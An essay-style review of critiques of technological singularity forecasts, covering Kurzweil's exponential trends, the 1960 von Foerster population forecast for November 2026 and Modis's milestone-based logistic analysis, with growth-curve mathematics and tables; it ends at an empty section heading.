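# Critiques of singularity forecasts based on exponential trends: Modis, Huebner and the later debate

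## What singularity forecasts claim, and the three growth curves behind them

The technological singularity is a predicted time when technological change becomes so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. Forecasters usually date it by extending a record of accelerating change, such as the falling price of computing or the shrinking gaps between great inventions, until the change becomes explosive. Most forecasts place it in this century. Critics have disputed these forecasts for decades. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that the curves behind them level off, and Jonathan Huebner, also a physicist, argued in 2005 that innovation had already been slowing for more than a century.

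The word "singularity" covers several ideas. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature and found three main groupings: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superhuman machines. One of the nine is progress that literally becomes infinite. He notes that few people, if any, think this is plausible, but critics have sometimes dismissed the whole subject as if everyone did.

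### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest of the three main forecasts is not based on a growth curve. Good (1962), a British statistician, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought science would then develop explosively. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the idea its lasting form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine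 within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, published his first piece on the Singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper given at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman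 intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built the most detailed forecast, and the one that Modis and most later critics attack. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, the methods produced by one stage help to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. In his account, success also attracts resources, which raise the growth rate itself. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but a successor takes over, a claim that Modis would later contest. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

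In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. To pass, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He usually gives the year as 2029, and he put the Singularity itself at 2045. *The Singularity* (2005), a review in Washington Monthly, called the basic hardware and software trends behind the forecast "pretty indisputable". Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He told the radio programme Science Friday that he was keeping 2029 as well, though he thought computers would probably pass the test sooner.

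Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, is a threshold he picked on a smooth curve, not a year in which the curve goes to infinity. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning. Kurzweil puts the computing capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each, so every year would add about as much capacity as all human brains have. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's purchases would come to a billion times the human total. Kurzweil places the Singularity there. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason for choosing a billion, or for thinking that the events of the early 2030s would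 fall short of a profound disruption. The objection seems right, and a lower threshold would have made the date earlier by a decade or more.

### A trend claim and a feedback claim

Singularity forecasts contain two claims that critics often treat as one. The trend claim is that a curve that fits the past will continue. The feedback claim is that machines able to design better machines would create a new feedback loop, which would change the pace of progress regardless of the earlier trend.

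Good makes only the feedback claim. Vinge makes it too, and uses a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, mainly to estimate when the Singularity will happen. Modis published a long attack in 2012, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, and Vinge's reply was printed with it. Vinge replied that the Singularity is exactly the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, and that the critical question is how much computation and software this would take. Kurzweil combines the claims. In *The Six Epochs* he describes machines that improve their own designs in an ever faster cycle, and he treats this cycle as what his formula for accelerating change predicts. On his account, people would eventually become too slow to keep the trend going, and the machines would take over from them.

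Historical data bear directly on the trend claim but very little on the feedback claim. Sandberg concludes that such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Proof that innovation had been slowing since 1900 would seriously undermine Kurzweil's curve but leave Good's argument largely unaffected.

This holds only roughly, because somebody has to build the first such machine, and a stalled trend could prevent that. Vinge himself wrote that if the human brain turned out to have far more computing power than most people assumed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would then have some very powerful hardware, but there would be no runaway and progress would end.

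The feedback claim is also incomplete, because a feedback loop can exist but be too weak to produce explosive growth. The outcome depends on how strongly growth responds to what has already accumulated, a relationship that the growth equation describes.

### Three laws of growth

Let x be the level of technology, population or computing power, and dx/dt how much it grows per year.

Exponential growth follows

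dx/dt = rx, with the solution x = x₀e^(rt),

where x₀ is the starting value and r the growth rate. Twice as much x brings twice as much growth, so the percentage rate stays the same for ever. So does the doubling time, which is about 0.69/r, or some 35 years at 2 percent.

Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = kx².

Here twice as much x brings four times as much growth, and the percentage rate rises in step with x. To solve the equation, look at 1/x instead of x. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls by the same amount k every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero at a definite date, and when 1/x reaches zero, x has become infinite. Writing t* for that date gives

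x = C/(t* − t), where C = 1/k and t* = 1/(kx₀).

Each doubling takes half the time remaining before t*. With 40 years left, the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after it 10, then 5, so infinitely many doublings fit before t*.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M), with the solution x = M/(1 + (M/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)).

M is the ceiling, and the bracket in the first equation is the share of the ceiling still unused. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest in absolute terms at half the ceiling, and then slows. Sandberg gives one reason why knowledge might grow this way. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and the remaining ones get harder to find. On that view, the Singularity is probably just the midpoint of the curve.

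All three curves in the table start at a value of 1 with an initial growth rate of 2 percent a year. This fixes the hyperbola's k at 0.02 and its t* at year 50. The S-curve has a ceiling of 5, and its r is 2.5 percent because growth is already slowed to four-fifths of r when the curve starts at a fifth of its ceiling.

| Year | S-curve (ceiling 5) | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
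| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 40 | 2.02 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 2.18 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 49 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 2.33 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 3.76 | 7.39 | – |
| 200 | 4.87 | 54.60 | – |

At year 10 the highest and lowest values are 3 percent apart, and most historical data have larger errors than that. The hyperbola becomes easy to distinguish within a few decades, but the exponential and the S-curve stay close for much longer. At year 40, when the S-curve has reached 40 percent of its ceiling, they still differ by only about 10 percent. So a good exponential fit is weak evidence that there is no ceiling. Estimating a ceiling from the early part of an S-curve is equally hard, which is a problem for the critics.

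Sandberg also discusses a law that includes both the exponential and the hyperbola,

dx/dt = gx^φ,

where the exponent φ (phi) measures the strength of the feedback. At φ = 1 growth is exponential. Anything above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, and below 1 the percentage growth rate falls as x rises. How far above 1 matters a good deal for the date. With the table's starting values φ = 2 gives infinity in 50 years, φ = 1.5 in 100 and φ = 1.1 in 500. No real quantity becomes infinite, of course, and Sandberg reads the singular date as a sign that the model will stop applying and something else will take over. It can still fit well until shortly before then.

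### Why an exponential has no date and no knee

An exponential curve is finite at every date, so there is no year in which it reaches a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2001 and 2005, when he wrote that growth rates would remain finite, though extraordinarily large, and in 2024 he called the Singularity a metaphor.

What he claims is in fact somewhat faster than a plain exponential. In the model of his 2001 essay, computing power rises in proportion to knowledge of how to build computers, and this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. That much yields ordinary exponential growth. He then multiplies the yearly gain in knowledge by spending on computation, which he assumes to be growing exponentially too, and the growth rate itself begins to climb. He calls the result a "double exponential", and he fits it to twentieth-century machines with the formula

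calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, a little over fourteen months in 2000, eight months in 2045 and four months in 2100. Growth is very fast but never becomes infinite, and the curve has no unusual feature in 2045.

The conclusion depends on Kurzweil's assumption that spending grows independently of knowledge. Sandberg asks why spending should not respond to the growth of knowledge. If it did, the model would behave like the equation with φ above 1 and would have a singular date after all. Kurzweil considered that kind of growth in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, and said he found an exponent above 1 hard to justify theoretically.

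An exponential curve has no "knee", although *The Six Epochs* places the world of 2005 close to one. The term refers to the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. But all stretches of an exponential curve of equal length have the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled, so the apparent bend depends on the chart. If a curve grows by 2 percent a year and reaches the top of a chart with a linear vertical axis at the right-hand edge, it passes a tenth of the chart's height about 115 years before that edge. The curve therefore seems to take off around 1885 on a chart ending in 2000, and around 1985 on one ending in 2100.

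Kurzweil's own parable illustrates the same point. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it. Their percentage growth rate stayed the same throughout, but by the end there were enough pads to notice, and to kill the fish. There may be a real level at which growth begins to matter, but identifying it requires facts about the lake or the economy, not just the growth curve.

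### What a logarithmic scale does

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. When the vertical axis is logarithmic and time runs along an ordinary horizontal axis, an exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and the supposed knee disappears. A hyperbola still bends upward and becomes vertical at t*. An S-curve starts out straight, then bends over until it is flat.

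This makes a logarithmic chart the natural tool for telling the three curves apart, but such a chart also makes large differences look small. The chart of computing per dollar in Kurzweil's 2024 book covers about seventeen powers of ten, so a factor of two takes up less than a fiftieth of its height. A slowdown that halved or quartered the final value would be easy to miss.

In 2001 Kurzweil reported that his data curved upward on a logarithmic chart, which he took as evidence of double exponential growth. In 2024 he described the equivalent chart as a roughly straight line, which would mean plain exponential growth, and he told Science Friday that it was absolutely straight. He also wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, whereas his 2001 formula implies a rise of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the two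 series do not measure quite the same thing, but the twentyfold gap is large enough to suggest that growth continued without the extra acceleration.

Kurzweil's charts of historical milestones use logarithmic scales on both axes, which changes the meaning of a straight line. On these charts, a straight line with a slope of one means that the gap between events shrinks in proportion to the time left before some end date. This is hyperbolic growth, and its singular date is whatever year the author took as "the present".

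### Stocks and flows

A stock is the total at a given moment, such as all the technology people have ever developed. A flow is the amount added per year, such as the number of new inventions. In the equations, x is the stock and dx/dt is the flow.

The distinction between stock and flow hardly matters for an exponential, because the flow is a fixed percentage of the stock and follows the same curve. It matters much more for an S-curve, where the flow rises, peaks when the stock reaches half its ceiling, and then falls, while the stock keeps rising. This bell-shaped flow is the logistic life cycle. In the table's example, the flow peaks around year 55. By year 111 the stock is four times its starting value, but the flow has returned to its starting level. Technology would then be more advanced than ever, even though progress had been slowing for half a century.

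Arguments about the Singularity easily slip between stocks (accumulated totals) and flows (yearly rates). Kurzweil calculated his 20,000 years of progress, a stock, from a flow by doubling the yearly rate every decade and adding up the century. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20,460 years, close to his figure, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800. AI Impacts finds a similar slip in Kurzweil's calculation of the 2045 date, which compares the hardware that industry makes in one year, a flow, with the total capacity of human brains, a stock. This makes little difference, because when output doubles every year, all the hardware ever made adds up to only about twice the latest year's production. Huebner's case for a slowdown depends much more on the choice of measure, because he counts innovations per year and divides them by world population.

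### Three ways to attack the forecasts

One criticism is that the trend is finite. Modis argues that every natural process that looks exponential eventually proves to be an S-curve. Some limit on material growth is hard to deny. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which is too slow to sustain exponential growth. He finds a limit on knowledge much less obvious. The height of any limit matters as much as its existence, since a trend with a thousandfold increase ahead of it could transform the world before it levelled off.

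Other critics argue that the slowdown has already begun. This claim is easier to test because it concerns measurements, and if true, it directly undermines the forecast dates even if the ceiling is unknown. But the answer can depend on whether one counts inventions, patents, economic output or calculations per dollar, and whether one counts them as totals or per year, per person or per researcher.

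The remaining criticism is that forecasters misread the historical record, and that the acceleration they describe never happened or took a different form. Lists of great events suffer from what Sandberg calls biasing memory effects, because people have more data on recent times and recent events may look more dramatic. People can also easily choose events that fit their expectations, knowingly or not. Critics can hold this view without believing that progress is slowing, since a biased list is also poor evidence of a slowdown.

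## The 1960 population forecast for November 2026

The singularity forecast with the most exact date was about human population, and the date has passed. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist who worked on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and his co-authors were his students. Their curve stayed close to the real population for more than thirty years and then failed completely.

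### From coalitions to infinity

The 1960 paper begins with the usual account of growth in animal populations. A population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate, and in most models it falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. If the growth rate falls linearly with population size, the population follows a logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow this curve reasonably well.

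People might be different, the authors argued, because they communicate. Animals that cannot coordinate play something close to a zero-sum game against each other. People form coalitions, and a fully connected humanity would act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population could then mean a stronger coalition and better living conditions, so the growth rate would rise with numbers. In symbols,

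dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/m), with the solution N = K/(t* − t)^m,

where N is the population, t* is the date at which it becomes infinite, and a, m and K are constants to be found from the data.

A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after they had dropped those that seemed merely to copy others. The best fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

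with a margin of 5.5 years on the date. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left, which is the case φ = 2 in the general growth law. The typical error against the 24 estimates was about 7 percent.

The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, but a margin of 5.5 years is too wide to support a specific day. The choice of day was probably a joke. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

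Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot nevertheless expressed considerable confidence in the year. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own extrapolation at only 4 percent beyond their last observation. Sixty-nine years is about 4 percent of two millennia, but the figure is misleading because the hyperbola has the population doubling infinitely many times in those years, after fewer than five doublings in the whole record up to 1958.

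Extrapolated backwards, the formula places the first human about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age of the universe the authors cited. They explained that very early people could hardly communicate, so the assumption behind the formula would not hold for them. They trusted the formula for the future because technology had kept pace with population for over 100 generations, and they expected it to do so for at least three more.

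They therefore rejected the common fear of famine and predicted that their descendants would instead be "squeezed to death". As a remedy, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", some mechanism for holding world population constant. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

### The objections of 1960 to 1962

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that demographers objected that humanity cannot double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop.

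Taken literally, this rules out only the last year and a half of the curve, since each doubling takes half the time remaining. But the same kind of reasoning also rules out much earlier years. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, or 14 percent for 2020. Even if nobody died, that would require one birth a year for every seven people alive, counting men, children and the old. Readers in 1960 could therefore have worked out that the curve had to fail well before 2026.

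The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the paper's forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The forecast was unreliable, but it took three decades to demonstrate this.

The authors answered their critics with what MacEachern calls spirited defences of the mathematics and the conclusions. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists their 1962 reply as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The original paper contains both projections, which state what follows if a trend continues, and forecasts, which state what will happen. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has grown before, but in the text the authors say they can predict doomsday to within about ten years.

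It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the forecast. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, which draws on von Foerster's papers, reports that he had trained as a magician and never wrote about demography again. When the journal sent him a letter it planned to print, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it after learning at the last moment that the letter was a joke. But his intentions make little difference to the test, because the curve was a real fit to published data, and textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited it, usually at face value, into the 1980s.

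### When the population left the curve

The table gives the formula's values at the start of each year. The real figures up to 2000 are based on the United Nations' dates for when the population reached each new billion, as listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The 2020 figure follows from the date of the eighth billion, which *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (Popular Science, 2026) gives as 2022. The last figure is a UN estimate that IBTimes UK reports.

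| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | about 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 | 14% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

For decades the formula underestimated world population. According to Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026), a 1975 review in *Science* compared a real population of 3.97 billion with a calculated 3.65 billion, and some researchers concluded that growth was even faster than forecast. Umpleby still described world population as "ahead of schedule" in the title of a 1987 article. According to MacEachern, the real population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead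 in 1994, but the real and calculated figures were so close by then that the disagreement hardly matters.

The growth rate had begun to fall some thirty years earlier. It peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to an ABC News report relayed by IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Johansen and Sornette, using older data, put the peak at 2.1 percent in 1970. On either estimate, the growth rate stopped rising within ten years of the paper's publication.

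The population stayed ahead of the formula for so long because it had built up a lead. Between 1960 and 1974 it grew by about 2 percent a year, compared with the formula's 1.7 percent, and by 1974 it was about 14 percent above the formula. The formula's rising growth rate overtook the real one during the 1970s, and the lead disappeared over the next two decades. The break was already visible in the growth rate thirty years before it could be seen in the totals.

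The population grew from 8 billion in 2022 to around 8.3 billion in October 2026, according to figures in Popular Science, so growth is now roughly 1 percent a year. The UN's 2024 projections have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and declining slightly by 2100. The forecast's margin of error does not account for the gap. With the date moved to 2032, the late end of that margin, and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020.

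When the day came, journalists treated it mostly as a curiosity. IBTimes UK cited the economist Javier Birchenall, who had told ABC News that the paper was a provocative warning about exceptional growth and not necessarily a prediction of literal doom. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), summarising a report by Ars Technica, described the model as one of exponential growth, a common mistake that obscures the forecast's distinctive feature, its date.

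### Why the acceleration ended

"Coalitions" are a loose explanation for a curve. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact one in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In his model, every person has some chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology A therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people:

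(dA/dt)/A = bN,

where b is the inventiveness of the average person. Kremer also assumed, following Malthus, that people lived near subsistence for most of history. Whenever better technology produced more food, the population grew until food per head was back at its old level. On a fixed amount of land this ties population to technology, so that N is proportional to some power s of A, and the population's percentage growth rate is s times that of technology. Combining the two gives

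dN/dt = sbN²,

which is the equation of hyperbolic growth. More people have more ideas, more ideas yield more food, and more food supports more people.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. He found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the mechanism better than another close fit to the world population curve would, because many mechanisms could produce the same curve.

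More food and wealth stopped leading to faster population growth. As countries grow richer, their death rates fall, and later their birth rates fall too, a sequence demographers call the demographic transition. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that population had grown mainly because fewer children died, not because people were having many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer. Access to contraception, women's education and the move to cities lowered birth rates further.

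A weakness of the 1960 analysis is that von Foerster and colleagues defined the growth rate as births minus deaths but fitted only the difference. If falling deaths produce the acceleration, the growth rate can never exceed the birth rate, and the acceleration must fade as fewer deaths remain to be prevented. Separate series for births and deaths would have shown this limit, though not when growth would reach it.

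Two experts interviewed in 2026 seem to disagree about how much anyone could have known. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, said that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." In his view, nobody in 1960 knew that the all-time peak in growth was near. Spears says specialists already understood where population growth came from and had no reason to expect it to keep speeding up. Both may well be right, because specialists who understood the mechanism could predict that the acceleration would end without knowing when.

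The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut that the paper called for. The evidence suggests that families made this change without a "peoplo-stat" and not in response to the warning. Spears describes a decades-long decline in essentially every part of the world, and he thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies of China and India.

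The case is discouraging for forecasters who rely on long trends. A curve that fitted two millennia of estimates to within 7 percent stopped describing the growth rate almost immediately after publication. The fit showed how the feedback loop had behaved while all its links held, but not whether they would continue to hold.

Critics of the Singularity cannot conclude from this that every feedback loop has such a weak link. This loop broke because people who became richer chose to have fewer children, a reason peculiar to human reproduction. Another part of the loop held, as the world mostly managed to feed itself, which the authors had expected. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, accepts that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity the curve pointed to, but suggests that AI could revive the loop by turning money into researchers.

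### A later date and a different reading

In 2001, the physicists Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with UN population data up to 1998, estimates of world output and several stock-market indices. They found that population had grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, but that its singular date was very hard to determine. When they fitted a simple curve of the 1960 type and left the date free, they got 2078, half a century later than von Foerster's date. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the 1960 model, also gets a reasonable fit with a date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

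The early data are uncertain as well. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 0, whereas Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of roughly 300 million. The 1960 margin of 5.5 years reflected only how much one set of estimates varied around one assumed curve, and the real uncertainty was decades.

To narrow the estimate, Johansen and Sornette added a ripple to the curve, with waves that come closer together as the singular date approaches. They had earlier reported the same pattern in share prices before market crashes. The rippled curve gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, and a related fit to the Dow Jones share index since 1790 gave 2053. They tested the population result by adding and removing data points at either end of the series. Seven of the eight versions agreed, all except the one that stopped in 1970. The ripple cut the typical error to about a quarter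 of its previous size, but the formula now had seven adjustable constants for a short series of population figures, and extra constants nearly always improve a fit.

They interpreted the singular date as an abrupt change of regime, like the point at which a heated liquid boils, and did not expect the population to become infinite. They thought the slowdown since 1970 was consistent with this, because friction and finite size smooth out a singularity in real systems before they reach it, and 1970 is only about 80 years before 2052, or 4 percent of the period they studied. They suggested that humanity had already entered the transition. They also thought that no new invention of the familiar kind could prevent the change, because invention is part of what drives the acceleration.

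Almost any population record would support this reading, because both acceleration and deceleration count as evidence for the coming change. The smooth part of their curve implies growth of about 5 percent a year by 2026, roughly five times the real rate. Their share-price curve allowed a clearer test. It projected that the Dow Jones would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600. They may still be right that humanity has entered a new regime, but if that regime is the demographic transition, falling birth rates explain it without a singularity in the 2050s.

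## Modis's milestones and Kurzweil's use of them, 2001 to 2006

Von Foerster and his students could count people, but there is no comparable count of change over the whole of history, so researchers usually measure its pace by listing major events and looking at the gaps between them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) listed 28 such events, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and concluded that the pace of change had just passed its peak. Three years later, Kurzweil plotted the same data in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change was still speeding up.

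### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

Modis began with 20 milestones that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. The milestones fitted a logistic curve, but critics objected that the choice of events might be biased. He therefore collected lists that other people had made. One was the Cosmic Calendar, in which the astronomer Carl Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single year. Others came from the American Museum of Natural History, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, books on human evolution and a 1991 symposium on the history of life. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, supplied his own list. Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself, partly because the others included almost nothing from the twentieth century.

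In his appendix, Modis called the twelve sources other than his own list independent. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, he made an exception of Boyer's list as well, because Boyer had sent it without dates and Modis had filled them in under the heavy influence of the other lists. Some of the remaining eleven sources are also weak. One was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the Internet, and Modis assigned the exact dates in Sagan's list and the museum's.

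The lists also seem to share material. As Modis reproduces them, Sagan's list and the symposium's both contain "Formation of the oldest rocks known on Earth", while Sagan's and Boyer's both contain "Widespread use of stone tools", with the same date. Scientists may agree on dates simply because the dates are correct, but those who chose the same events as milestones may have read each other's lists.

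Modis counted 302 dates, although the dated events in his appendix add up to 283. Different authors often gave different dates for the same event, and their dates for the Big Bang ranged from 13 to 20 billion years ago. He combined the dates by sorting them into buckets that were wider further back in time, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of one canonical milestone. The averaging produced some odd dates, such as 55 million years ago for the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which is about ten million years too late because other events share its cluster.

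### How a gap becomes an amount of change

Modis wanted to measure the growth of complexity, but he found no definition of complexity that he could apply to both galaxies and economies. He used the gaps between milestones instead. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows:

importance = change × time to the next milestone.

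He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important. If I stands for that common importance and ΔT for the time to the next milestone, the change ΔC that a milestone introduces is

ΔC = I/ΔT.

A short gap therefore means a large change. The table shows the size of the change for each of the last four milestones, with I = 1. The last two columns give the gaps implied by Modis's two fitted curves, calculated from the constants in his paper.

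| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next (years) | Change (1/gap) | Gap on logistic fit | Gap on exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25. Steam engine, political revolutions | 223 | 123 | 0.008 | 108 | 130 |
| 26. Electricity, radio, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 0.020 | 62 | 61 |
| 27. DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.022 | 42 | 29 |
| 28. Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown | unknown | 38 | 13 |

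The change that the Internet brought has no value yet, because the formula needs the date of milestone 29.

Modis defended his assumption that the milestones are equally important by arguing that only the very greatest events make such a list, so differences in their importance should be small compared with the average. But he also wrote that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs. By that rule, his milestones are unlikely to be equally important, because some contain one or two events and others contain eight.

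The formula also gives strange results. About 1.9 billion years separate the origin of life from the next milestone, while only 45 years separate the cluster around the transistor and nuclear energy from the one that follows it. If all milestones are equally important, the events of the mid-twentieth century brought about 42 million times as much change as the origin of life. Modis accepted that his analysis describes the universe from a human point of view, and thought that in a way this was the only view that counted. That view may suit a history of human experience, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim to have found a law that has held since the Big Bang.

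Kurzweil raised a different objection. He pointed out that the gaps between milestones had shrunk steadily, but complexity had sometimes fallen, as it did in mass extinctions. Modis replied in his review that an extinction makes room for new species, and that by the next milestone the world is more complex than it was before the extinction. This is plausible for the extinction that ended the dinosaurs. But it assumes that complexity recovers before the next milestone, and the formula cannot be used to test this because its only measure of complexity is the gaps themselves.

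### Two curves and their forecasts

Modis plotted change against each milestone's number, from 1 to 28, rather than its date, because no ordinary exponential or logistic curve could fit a record that is nearly empty for billions of years and then suddenly crowded. He fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped logistic life cycle to these points. The life cycle peaked just before milestone 28, at about 1990.

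To turn the curves into dates, Modis reversed the formula and read each predicted change as a gap. His original paper counted the gaps from 2000, which put the next three milestones on the logistic curve at about 2038, 2083 and 2152. Later he counted from 1995, the date of the last milestone. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis gave these forecasts:

| Milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
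|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Boyer's list ended with two future events, which Modis left out of the fit. In the first, human activities devastate species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear. In 2006, Modis suspected that many scientists would agree with the first, and with his estimate that the next milestone would come 13.4 to 38 years after 1995.

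Modis preferred the logistic curve partly on statistical grounds, giving it a confidence level of 70 percent, against 30 percent for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that random scatter would produce a misfit at least as large if that curve were the true one. Neither curve fails this test, and the figures are not 70-to-30 odds in favor of the logistic.

A direct comparison favours the logistic curve more strongly. It has one more adjustable constant and lowers the chi-squared statistic, a measure of misfit, from 28.3 to 20.2. Chance would produce so large a drop less than 1 percent of the time, if the error margins are right. But Modis had only one date for some milestones, such as those of the last hundred years, so he could not estimate their error from a spread of dates and arbitrarily assigned them the average error. The two curves separate at the recent end of the record, where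 these milestones fall. Modis later called the better fit a weak argument.

Much of the difference comes from the 45-year gap between milestones 27 and 28, which the logistic fit puts at 42 years and the exponential at only 29. Both milestones come from Modis's own list, since Sagan's covers the twentieth century in a single entry. If Modis had added a 1978 milestone for the personal computer, the last two gaps would have been 28 and 17 years, close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential predicts. Most of the evidence that change had peaked would then have vanished. The forecast of a slowdown therefore depends on whether the personal computer deserves a place beside the transistor, which is a matter of taste.

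Modis had one outside check, a list of thirteen "critical transitions" that a reviewer had pointed him to in a book on evolution by Richard Coren. A logistic curve fitted them very well, but its midpoint was around 1860, some 130 years earlier than the midpoint of his own curve. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement, given how coarse Coren's list was, but conceded that it must be fortuitous.

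Modis also preferred the logistic curve on grounds of common sense. The exponential curve implied that all future milestones would arrive within 26 years, so people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever take place, which he considered absurd.

### Why the exponential reaches a finite date

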